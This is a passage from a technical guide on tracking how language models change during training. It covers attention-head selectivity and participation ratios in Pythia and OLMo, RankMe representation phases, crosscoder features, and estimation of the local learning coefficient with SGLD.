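The method assumes that the direction keeps its meaning as the model changes. Qian and colleagues provide some support for this with Amber. They computed a truthfulness direction from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of AmberChat, the fine-tuned chat model. This raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 0.37 to 0.68, about the same as with a direction from AmberChat itself (0.66). The direction had remained useful through the rest of pretraining and fine-tuning, although the researchers searched for the layer and strength that worked best.

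Duan's results are a reason for caution about trait directions, which are in effect frozen probes without a threshold. A projection can also shift because fine-tuning changed the style or length of the answers the model is preparing to write. Developers can check for such general drift by logging projections onto a few random directions and unrelated traits. If only the sycophancy projection moves, they should run a small behavioural test for sycophancy at that checkpoint. If all the projections move together, they should recompute the directions on the current model before drawing conclusions about any one trait.

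## Attention-head scores and the spectrum of activations

Two measurements of a model's internals don't need the labelled examples that probes and trait directions depend on. One is how strongly each attention head attends to a chosen position in a synthetic sequence, and the other is how many directions a set of activations occupies. A single pass over a fixed batch gives both for every head.

### Head selectivity

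Xu built 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens to score heads for induction. Each contains a random pair of tokens, A followed by B, surrounded by filler, and ends with a second A. At that last position, an induction head should attend to B. The same sequences give scores for previous-token heads, attention sinks and duplicate-token heads (which attend to the earlier A).

The selectivity ratio compares the attention weight on the target with an even spread. If a head puts weight $a$ on $k$ target positions in a sequence of $T$ tokens,

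$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{a}{1/(T-k)} = a\,(T-k).$$

With 256 tokens and one target, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 1, and a score of 50 corresponds to a weight of 0.20. The highest possible score should be 255, but *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports scores of up to about $10^8$. The calculation probably divides by the average weight that the head put on the other positions. In that case, a score of 50 corresponds to a weight of 0.16, and the score grows without limit as the weight approaches 1. Increasing the weight from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the score by about ten. The raw weight is easier to plot because it stays between 0 and 1.

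Xu estimated the noise in these scores by measuring attention to random targets in Pythia 1B, with 500 draws at each of five checkpoints. The 99th percentile stayed between 1.4 and 2.1, far below the threshold of 50 for an induction head. The highest single score was 767, so the percentile is a safer reference than the maximum. Early in Pythia's training, the baseline weights were too small for 16-bit arithmetic, so the scores needed 32 bits. Averaging over several positions also helps, because about a fifth of the previous-token and current-token labels in a 124M GPT-2 model changed when Xu repeated the test elsewhere in the sequence.

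### Counting directions

A head that always attends to the first token adds nearly the same vector whatever the text. An induction head's output depends on B, so it varies from sequence to sequence. To measure this variation, developers collect the head's outputs at the last position as the rows of a matrix. They then compute its singular values $\sigma_i$, which give the size of the outputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy-based participation ratio is

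$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

If the squared singular values are 8, 4, 2 and 2, the shares $p_i$ are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the entropy is $1.75 \ln 2 = 1.21$, and the participation ratio is $e^{1.21} = 3.4$. With four values, the ratio ranges from 1, when only one is non-zero, to 4, when all are equal. Elsewhere, "participation ratio" often means $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which is 2.9 in this example, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

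RankMe applies the same formula to a whole layer. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) computes it from the last layer's activations at the final token of each of 15,000 web-text sequences. RankMe assumes that the activations have a mean of zero, so each $p_i$ is a share of their variance.

Both measures can fall without any loss of information. If the largest singular value in the example triples, its square rises from 8 to 72 and the effective dimension drops from 3.4 to 1.5, even though the other three directions are unchanged. A head can also have a high value without having learned anything. In Pythia, heads in the first layer start training with a participation ratio near 60, because random attention mixes different tokens in every sequence. That is almost the maximum in the 160M and 410M models,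 whose heads have 64 dimensions each.

### Induction heads and sinks in three models

Xu applied both measurements to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1B of its 7B parameters for each token. The study design specified ten checkpoints per model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, though the limitations section gives eight for OLMoE. Xu classified a head as an induction head if it scored at least 50 for induction, and as a sink if it scored at least 30 for the first token and higher for that token than for any other target.

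The intervals below run from the last listed checkpoint before each milestone to the first one after it, in training tokens.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads | 1B to 6B | 10B to 23B | by 20B (first checkpoint) |
| Sinks reach 10% of heads | 1B to 6B | 117B to 264B | 20B to 41B |
| Sinks reach 50% of heads | 80B to 300B | 117B to 264B | 104B to 419B |
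| Sinks at the end of training | 58% | 81% | 76% |

In all three models, attention sinks took at least five times as many tokens to spread to half the heads as the first three induction heads took to form. Xu gives factors of 11.5 for OLMo and 21 for OLMoE, but these date each milestone to the first checkpoint after it. In Pythia, the first sinks and the induction heads appeared between the same two checkpoints, so their order is unknown.

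The most striking change was in OLMo, where sinks rose from 7.4 per cent of heads at 117 billion tokens to 70.3 per cent at 264 billion, the next checkpoint in the study. All 19 sinks at the first of these checkpoints were in layers 3 to 5 (counting from 0), but by the second, every layer from 2 to 15 had some. Layers 0 and 1 had no sinks at any checkpoint of any model, so a developer watching for the first ones should look at the middle layers.

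These checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, too far to show how abrupt the change was. It could have been a steady rise of less than one percentage point per 1,000 steps. The threshold may also exaggerate the jump. If the weight on the first token rose slowly from 0.08 to 0.15 in many heads at once, those heads would all become "sinks" at about the same time. A histogram of raw weights would show whether this happened, and any checkpoints that Ai2 saved in between would narrow down when the change occurred.

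The share of sinks rose more gradually in OLMoE. Xu attributes the difference to the mixture-of-experts architecture, assuming that both models were trained on the same corpus. Because the comparison includes only one training run of each model, it can't rule out chance or other differences between the models as the cause.

### Turnover and ablations

Only about a third of the heads that passed the induction screen at the start or end passed it both times, but the reasons differed between models. OLMo kept its one early induction head and gained two more. Pythia lost three early heads and gained at least one. In OLMoE, the scores of the two highest-scoring early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

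To test whether the lost heads still mattered, Xu set their outputs to zero and measured how often the model's top prediction was B. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads removed | What they became | Change when the circuit first formed | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three early induction heads | Sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | — | — | −3.8 |
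| OLMoE: early induction heads that dropped out | Mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: one of these | Duplicate-token head | — | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: another of these | Sink | — | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: a duplicate-token head that never passed the induction screen | Unchanged | — | −3.2 |

Heads that became sinks stopped contributing to copying, but the head that had switched to attending to the earlier A still contributed. Xu's explanation is that finding the earlier A is a step in copying that the induction screen doesn't measure. A falling count of induction heads doesn't mean that a model is losing the ability to copy. Logging the loss on repeated sequences alongside the count would show whether the model is losing that ability in a particular run.

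The models' poor performance on this test makes the ablations less conclusive. At the end of training, accuracy with all heads intact was 4.05 per cent for Pythia, 4.80 per cent for OLMoE and 1.00 per cent for OLMo (20 correct predictions out of 2,000). Pythia must have scored better when its induction heads first formed, since removing three of them at that point lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. Random removals also had erratic effects. When Xu removed 11 random heads from the relevant layers of Pythia, accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 36 per cent across nine random selections.

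For the turnover results, Xu compared each group with four to eight random removals. Removing the OLMoE head that never passed the induction screen had an effect 5.6 standard deviations from their mean, which is fairly good evidence even with so few controls. Results on natural text also support the screen. Removing OLMoE's four final induction heads affected accuracy on repeated tokens in web text 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. For a new run, the loss on repeated random sequences would be a better test, because it uses every token in the second half and is still informative when accuracy is near zero.

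### Whether the participation ratio rises first

Xu reports that all ten final induction heads across the three models had an elevated participation ratio at or before the checkpoint where each passed the induction screen. The worked example is head 4 in layer 4 of Pythia 1B.

| Tokens | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54B | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07B | 13.2 | 3.9 |
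| 6.3B | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 21B | 35.6 | 150.7 |
| 300B | 28.3 | 181.6 |

Xu estimates that selectivity passed 50 after about twelve times as many tokens as it took for the participation ratio to rise. But the participation ratio could have risen at any point between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and selectivity could have passed 50 at any point between 1.07 and 6.3 billion, so the true factor could be anywhere from 2 to 47. The noise measurements on Pythia 1B include an extra checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens, where the highest induction score was already 125, so at least one head had passed the threshold by then.

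The meaning of the early rise is also unclear. Once a head copies a different token in each sequence, its outputs have to vary, so a high participation ratio is almost guaranteed when the head forms. Only an earlier rise could serve as a warning. At 0.54 billion tokens, however, this head gave B less weight than uniform attention would have. Its output already depended on the text, but in some way unrelated to induction.

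A warning is useful only if it rarely occurs in heads that never join the circuit. Xu doesn't report how often the participation ratio rises in such heads, though it did rise in induction heads that later dropped out. The closest evidence is a ranking of all 384 heads in Pythia 410M. For each head, Xu added up the participation ratio (minus 1) over the logarithm of training tokens. The top 30 included 3 of the model's 11 induction heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Using the ranking as a forecast would have meant choosing 27 wrong heads and missing 8 right ones. Most of the top 30 attended to the current or the preceding token. The ranking also used data from after the induction heads had formed, so a ranking made beforehand would probably do worse.

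The signal can also miss important heads. Xu trained a 51M model with six random seeds to recall a code word from earlier in a text. With one seed, the participation ratio of four first-layer heads rose from about 2 to more than 20 as the model learned the task. Removing them later cut accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent, while removing four other heads from that layer had no effect. With another seed, the same method picked four heads in the last two layers, and removing those cut accuracy from 53 to 27 per cent. Removing the same four first-layer heads as in the first model cut it to 25 per cent, although the method had not picked them for this seed.

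More closely spaced checkpoints would help. In the 124M GPT-2 model, which had a checkpoint about every 200 steps, five induction heads all reached a participation ratio of 15 between steps 800 and 1,000. The same five heads still passed the screen after the run continued on a different collection of web text, and the share of sinks stayed at 20.1 per cent, so a modest change of data does not necessarily affect head scores. A proper test of the early-warning claim would fix a threshold in advance, apply it to every head, and count how many of the passing heads later become induction heads. The ten seeds of PolyPythias would allow this test on models of up to 410M parameters.

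### Phases of representation geometry

Whole-layer measurements can't identify a circuit, but they can show broader changes. Li and colleagues tracked RankMe through the training of OLMo 2 1B and 7B and Pythia models from 160M to 12B. The loss fell almost steadily, while RankMe went through three phases:

1. In the "warmup" phase, while the learning rate was rising, RankMe collapsed. The models produced repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt.
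2. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, RankMe grew two- or threefold.
3. In the "compression-seeking" phase, it fell again as variance became concentrated in the leading directions.

A second measure, the exponent $\alpha$ of a power law fitted to the sorted variances, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, showed the same phases. The exponent rises when variance becomes more concentrated. The phases also appeared in intermediate layers and with other test texts. However, OLMo 2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression later in training, so the phases do not follow a fixed schedule.

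To connect the phases with behaviour, Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models' probabilities for answers in TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, with those of a simple statistical model. For each token, the statistical model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the training data and counts what followed it. In 72 per cent of cases, the match was four tokens or shorter. The rank correlation between the two models' probabilities rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. This resembles the behavioural phases Michaelov and colleagues described, in which reliance on five-word sequences climbed and then settled.

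Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose mostly during compression, which Li and colleagues link to learning from longer contexts. The test format may also explain the delay, since TriviaQA requires written answers.

In six models, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with RankMe across checkpoints (−0.62 to −0.89). Any two quantities that trend over the same run will be correlated, so these figures are weak evidence of a direct link. The correlation also can't be negative throughout training, because accuracy rose while RankMe was rising.

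An experiment on Pythia-1B gives reason to doubt that compression itself improves performance. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance, SciQ accuracy fell from 84 to 23 per cent, about the level of guessing. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 85 per cent. The information needed for this test therefore lay mostly outside those ten directions.

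The phases may be a general result of training on text. Li and colleagues reproduced them in a tiny linear model where, as in language modelling, some outputs were much more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were outputs. The model first separated the common outputs, which raised the effective dimension. It then fitted the rare ones by reusing existing directions, which lowered it. Removing either condition eliminated the final compression. If the same explanation holds for large models, the end of the expansion is a normal stage of a healthy run and needn't coincide with any new ability. Developers would also recognize the peak only after RankMe had been falling for a while.

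During post-training of an 8B model based on Llama 3.1, RankMe rose in supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning but fell in reinforcement learning. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when given 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when given 256. A falling RankMe might therefore be a sign that a model's answers are becoming less varied. Because this result comes from one model, a developer who sees RankMe fall should check whether variety has dropped by sampling many answers to a few problems.

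### Comparison with learned features

Crosscoders, the feature-learning networks that Bayazit and colleagues used, give a more detailed picture of representation change but require much more compute. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained them on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. Each feature has a separate output vector for every checkpoint, and a penalty during the crosscoder's training shrinks the vector wherever the feature isn't needed. The vector's length at a checkpoint therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present there.

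The measurements that take little compute are consistent with this account of the early reorganization. Most features began to form around step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), and their directions before and after that point were nearly perpendicular. In Pythia 1B, the participation ratio of the example head had jumped by step 256, and the strongest induction score had reached 125 by step 1,000. Some features were already present in the untrained network and later decayed. Similarly, the participation ratios of first-layer heads started high and fell. The models differ in size, so only the approximate timing is comparable.

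Head scores and features seem to give different timings for induction. Ge and colleagues found that features based on the preceding token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000 in Pythia-6.9B, but that most induction features formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Pythia 1B had at least three induction heads by step 3,000. The difference between heads and features may account for the gap. An early head can copy tokens in general, while each of the 827 induction features responds to particular patterns, which the model may learn to represent separately much later. Induction features may therefore still be developing after the head scores level off.

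Features also lasted longer than the roles of individual heads. Most features were present at more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. For comparison, a feature that formed at step 1,000 and survived to the end would be present at 66 per cent. This persistence is compatible with turnover among induction heads, because different heads can produce the same feature at different times.

RankMe is a poor measure of the number of features. Ge and colleagues found that more complex features tended to peak later in training, though the correlation was modest (0.31, for 100 features that a language model graded for complexity). If many of these features formed while RankMe was falling, the model was adding features as its effective dimension shrank. This is possible because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions.

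Bayazit and colleagues found that their crosscoders reconstructed activations less accurately when the checkpoints were further apart in training. Replacing the original activations with the reconstructions usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2. For the most distant checkpoints, the loss rose by about 0.35, and more of the learned features never activated. The crosscoder may therefore have failed to capture some features that appear to be missing from an early checkpoint.

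## The local learning coefficient: definition, estimation and results in small models

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the loss constrains a model's parameters near their current values. If many parameters can change, singly or together, without raising the loss, the LLC is low. It therefore differs from RankMe and the participation ratio, which count directions among a model's activations. Computing the LLC requires no labelled examples and no guess about which circuit might form, so in principle it can detect changes that nobody thought to test for. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can produce the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to single points in a neural network's parameter space and proposed a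 practical way to estimate it.

### Volume near a minimum

Take a parameter setting $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss $L$, and draw a small ball $B$ around it. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of settings in the ball whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum:

$$V(\epsilon) = \mathrm{vol}\{w \in B : L(w) - L(w^*) < \epsilon\}.$$

As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero, this volume follows a law of the form

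$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\ln \epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The whole number $m$, called the multiplicity, is 1 in the simplest cases, and the logarithm then drops out. Three small examples, each with a minimum of zero at the origin, show how the exponent behaves:

- $L = w^2$. The loss is below $\epsilon$ when $|w| < \epsilon^{1/2}$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$. The LLC is 1/2.
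- $L = w^4$. The interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so the LLC is 1/4. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold makes this interval about 3.2 times shorter, compared with ten times shorter for $w^2$.
- $L = (u+v)^2$. The low-loss settings form a strip along the line $u = -v$. Its width is $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon^{1/2}$, and its length inside the ball hardly depends on $\epsilon$, so the area is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$. The LLC is 1/2, although there are two parameters.

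In the third example, substituting $s = u+v$ and $t = u-v$ turns the loss into $s^2$, which does not depend on $t$. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of variables alters the LLC. Such a change can alter the curvature. For example, replacing $w$ with $10w$ turns the loss $w^2$ into $100w^2$, which has a hundred times the curvature. The interval where the loss stays within a given tolerance becomes ten times shorter, but this is true at every tolerance, so the exponent is still 1/2.

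When the loss is quadratic in all $d$ parameters, the LLC, written $\lambda$, is $d/2$. Each unused direction lowers it by 1/2, so $2\lambda$ is a rough count of effective parameters. Neural networks have many unused directions. If a network multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$, and the correct output is always zero, its loss is proportional to $u^2v^2$ and every setting with $u=0$ or $v=0$ is optimal. The LLC at the origin is 1/2, with a multiplicity of 2.

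A low LLC means that a function is easy for a particular model to represent, but the function isn't necessarily simple. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one parameter, $f(x) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ copies its input and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has an LLC of 1/16 and the copying function 1/2, because even fairly large changes in $w$ near $w=0$ barely affect the output.

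### The estimator

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead sample parameter settings near $w^*$, favouring those with low loss, and record how much higher their loss is on average. The sampling distribution is

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\},$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ data points. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and the localization strength $\gamma$ keeps samples near the checkpoint.

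To see why the average reveals $\lambda$, ignore the localization term and suppose that $V(\epsilon) = c\epsilon^\lambda$. The volume at an excess loss close to $\epsilon$ is then proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}$, and each setting there has weight $e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$. The average excess loss is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \epsilon\cdot\epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\epsilon}\,d\epsilon}{\int_0^\infty \epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\epsilon}\,d\epsilon} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta}.$$

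Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the estimator:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right].$$

Lau and colleagues derive the same formula from the free energy, $F_n = -\ln\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$, where $\varphi$ is a prior distribution over parameters near $w^*$. Watanabe showed that $F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\ln n$ for large $n$, and that the average of $nL_n(w)$ approximates $F_n$ when $\beta = 1/\ln n$. Subtracting $nL_n(w^*)$ from this average and dividing by $\ln n$ gives the estimator above.

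*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets $n\beta$ to 21.7 for a small language model. If a checkpoint has a loss of 3.0 nats and the sampled settings have an average loss of 4.5, the LLC estimate is 21.7 × (4.5 − 3.0) = 32.6. With a million data points and $\beta = 1/\ln n$, $n\beta$ would be about 72,400, and the same estimate would correspond to an average excess loss of only 0.00045 nats. The LLC is defined in the limit as the tolerance approaches zero, whereas the first calculation describes the loss surface at a scale of more than a nat, so the two could give quite different answers for the same model.

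### Sampling with SGLD

Exact sampling isn't feasible for a network, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. The sampler starts from a copy of the checkpoint and repeats the update

$$\Delta w_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\left[-n\beta\,\nabla L_b(w_t) + \gamma\,(w^*-w_t)\right] + \mathcal{N}(0,\eta),$$

where $L_b$ is the loss on a batch of $b$ examples and $\eta$ is the step size.

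1. Draw a batch, compute its loss and gradient, and save the loss.
2. Move the parameters down the gradient, and pull them back towards the checkpoint in proportion to how far they have travelled.
3. Add independent random noise with variance $\eta$ to every parameter.
4. After enough steps, discard the early losses (the burn-in) and average the rest.
5. Subtract the checkpoint's own loss and multiply by $n\beta$.

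Each update takes roughly as much compute as an ordinary training step. The sequence of settings is called a chain, and developers usually run several from the same checkpoint.

The step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain doesn't spread far enough before it ends, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate and sometimes make it diverge. To detect these errors, Lau and colleagues use the acceptance probability from a related algorithm, which compares the probability of each step with that of its reverse. They recommend an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average means the steps are too large, although the paper's appendix states the adjustment backwards. Larger networks also need smaller steps and longer chains. Lau and colleagues used a step size of $5\times10^{-7}$ and 10,000 steps for linear networks with about 1,000 parameters,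 and $2\times10^{-8}$ and 50,000 steps for those with 100 million.

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets the scale of loss that the chain explores. With the theoretical choice, $\beta = 1/\ln n$, $n\beta$ grows with the dataset, and the step size must shrink until the gradient term dominates the noise. Hoogland and colleagues therefore replaced $n$ with the batch size $b$, so that $n\beta = b/\ln b$, which is about 21.7 for their batches of 100.

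Localization has a less obvious effect. Consider a direction in which the loss rises as $hx^2/2$. Under exact sampling, it contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. This approaches the theoretical 1/2 only when $n\beta h$ is much larger than $\gamma$. With $n\beta = 21.7$ and $\gamma = 100$, a direction with $h = 4.6$ contributes 1/4, and flatter directions contribute less. The estimate therefore depends on curvature even though the LLC itself doesn't.

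*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that estimates for one trained model varied by orders of magnitude when only the localization and step size changed. Developers should therefore keep every setting fixed throughout a run and shouldn't compare values between studies. Settings can differ widely even within a single paper. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes from $10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-3}$ for five experiments. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) treats the localization radius as a choice of scale and the chain length as a consistency check, which is sensible because a longer chain should leave a good estimate unchanged.

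Lau and colleagues advise continuing burn-in until the saved losses stop rising, since even a slow upward slope can mean that the coefficient is seriously underestimated. In their experiments, they discarded the first 90 per cent of each chain. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps for the language model and reused the same batches and random noise at every checkpoint. This reuse smooths the curve, with the same benefit and risk as repeating test items.

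### Signs of a bad run

A plot of the saved losses against the number of sampling steps reveals most failures.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The loss explodes or becomes "not a number" | Steps too large | Smaller steps and a longer chain |
| The loss is still rising at the end | Steps too small or too few | More steps, or slightly larger ones |
| The loss falls below the checkpoint's, and the estimate may turn negative | The chain has moved to a better setting | Stronger localization, smaller steps or a shorter chain |
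| Very different checkpoints get similar estimates | Localization outweighs the gradient | Weaker localization |
| Chains from one checkpoint disagree widely | Some spread is normal, but single chains may have failed | Inspect each chain and run more of them |

Settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints, so Hoogland and colleagues tested theirs at several stages of the run.

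Negative estimates are a particular risk during training, because the definition of the LLC requires a local minimum and a model partway through a run is rarely at one. If the loss slopes downwards in some direction, the samples drift that way and their loss falls below the checkpoint's. Along a direction with slope $g$ and no curvature, exact sampling adds $-(n\beta g)^2/\gamma$ to the estimate. With $n\beta = 21.7$ and $\gamma = 100$, a slope of 0.5 subtracts 1.2 and a slope of 5 subtracts 118. Stronger localization reduces this error but also suppresses more of the flat directions that the LLC is supposed to count.

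Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training when localization was strong enough, but they describe why the method works away from minima as an open problem. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes an alternative that doesn't require a minimum, which is to measure the volume of nearby parameter settings whose predictions stay close to the checkpoint's. The paper reports that a few samples give a reasonable estimate.

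### Samplers tested against known values

The true LLC is unknown for most networks. The main exception is the deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by a series of matrices. Many combinations of matrices have the same product, so these networks are highly degenerate, meaning that their parameters can change in many ways without affecting the loss. A formula Aoyagi published in 2024 gives their lowest LLC exactly. Lau and colleagues found that SGLD estimates closely matched the formula for networks of up to 100 million parameters, although some chains diverged.

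Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, built a more demanding test from the same kind of network. They generated settings with known LLCs, some highly degenerate and others more typical, then ran five samplers at a range of step sizes. The best was SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which adjusts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradient. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found that this version worked better than plain SGLD on deep linear networks.

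Every sampler had a step size at which its average error was close to zero, but with plain SGLD a significant fraction of the estimates diverged at that step size. Preconditioned SGLD was accurate over a wider range and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly, which matters more than absolute accuracy when reading a curve. When its steps were too large, its failures were obvious, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values. Hitchcock and Hoogland saw the same contrast when they tracked attention heads in a four-layer transformer, but they could check only whether those estimates were consistent, since the true values are unknown.

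Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate settings but was accurate at typical ones. If a model becomes more degenerate during training, plain SGLD could therefore exaggerate the fall in its LLC. The preconditioned version overestimated the LLC at typical settings. Deep linear networks are also a narrow test, and existing proofs that SGLD converges rely on assumptions that these networks violate. A good score on the benchmark supports the choice of sampler but does not guarantee accurate values in a language model.

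### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues used plain SGLD to follow two kinds of transformer through training. The language model had two attention layers, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters, and trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile. The other model had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its context. Each sequence had its own hidden vector $t$ and contained pairs of inputs $x_k$ and outputs $y_k = t\cdot x_k + \text{noise}$, so the model had to infer $t$ from the earlier pairs.

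They divided each run into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off. The reasoning comes from the free energy formula, in which a higher loss and a higher LLC both raise the free energy. Suppose setting A has a loss 0.01 nats higher than setting B, but an LLC lower by 10. A has the lower free energy as long as $0.01n < 10\ln n$, which holds up to about $n = 9{,}100$. With more data, B has the lower free energy, and a Bayesian learner would switch to it abruptly. A plateau in the LLC might then mark a period when the model stays near one setting before moving to another. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, so this analogy motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

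The procedure for finding the boundaries has three steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the LLC estimates with a Gaussian process.
2. Calculate its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step.
3. Place a boundary where the slope crosses zero, or where its absolute value has a local minimum below a chosen tolerance.

The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance and whether the scale is logarithmic. Once these are set, a program can find the boundaries without further judgment. But the smoothing uses later checkpoints as well as earlier ones, so the procedure divides a finished run and would need changes to work during training.

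In the table, LM marks stages of the language model and LR marks stages of the regression model. Changes in loss are measured on held-out data.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions approach bigram frequencies |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Model starts to use token positions and learns common three- and four-token sequences |
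| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form and the in-context learning score drops |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Model predicts about zero, the best guess without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Model learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Performance worsens on unusually large inputs; many normalization weights go to zero |
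| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Both changes continue, and the collapse of weights spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found |

The stages cover the whole of each run, so every change falls within one of them, and only changes that begin or end near a boundary support the division. The boundary between LM1 and LM2 has good support. The gap between the model's predictions and the bigram frequencies was smallest near that point, within 0.3 nats of the lowest possible value. Setting the position vectors to zero barely changed the loss before the boundary but raised it afterwards. The boundary between LM3 and LM4 is less clear, because the scores of the previous-token heads rose through both stages. The induction scores rose in LM4.

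The heads had begun to work together before their attention patterns showed it. During LM2, Hoogland and colleagues found increasing overlap between what the future previous-token heads wrote and what the future induction heads read. They calculated this composition score from the parameters alone:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\,W_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_F}.$$

Here $W_{OV}$ determines what the earlier head writes, $W_{QK}$ determines how the later head matches queries with keys, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Calculating this score requires no text and almost no compute, so developers could log it for every pair of heads in a small model. As with the participation ratio, they would need to check how often it rises in pairs that never form a circuit.

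The study does not establish why the LLC dropped during LM3 even though the loss fell and a new component formed. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible. The drop is small, equivalent to about 0.07 nats in the average excess loss of the samples. Still, the first four stages appeared in all five runs with different seeds, so the drop probably isn't due only to chance in a single run. For LM5, they found no corresponding change in structure or behaviour. Late estimates were noisy, and in three of the five runs the procedure divided LM5 further.

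### Changes that the loss barely shows

The regression model gives the clearest case in which the LLC indicated a change that was barely visible in the average loss. During LR3 and LR4 together, the loss fell by 0.12, about 5 per cent of its fall in the first two stages, while the LLC fell by 56.4, a third of its earlier rise. Meanwhile, the model's output came to depend on only a handful of dimensions as many weights in its final normalization layer went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the drop in the LLC, because many parameters no longer affected the output. Plain SGLD may have exaggerated the drop, but the collapse of the weights and the worse performance on large inputs are independent evidence of a real change.

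Hoogland and colleagues also tracked two ordinary measures of curvature, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). These revealed only one of the four boundaries in the regression model. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the LLC was still rising.

The language model's loss fell by similar amounts in stages LM4 and LM5, but its LLC rose nearly five times as much in LM4, when the induction heads formed.

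Training settings can also change the LLC. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values, using five seeds for each experiment. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower LLCs and higher test accuracy, including in runs where the training loss reached zero. Developers should therefore plot the learning rate beside an LLC curve, as they would for slice losses, before attributing a change in the LLC to a new circuit.

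### Single heads and chosen data

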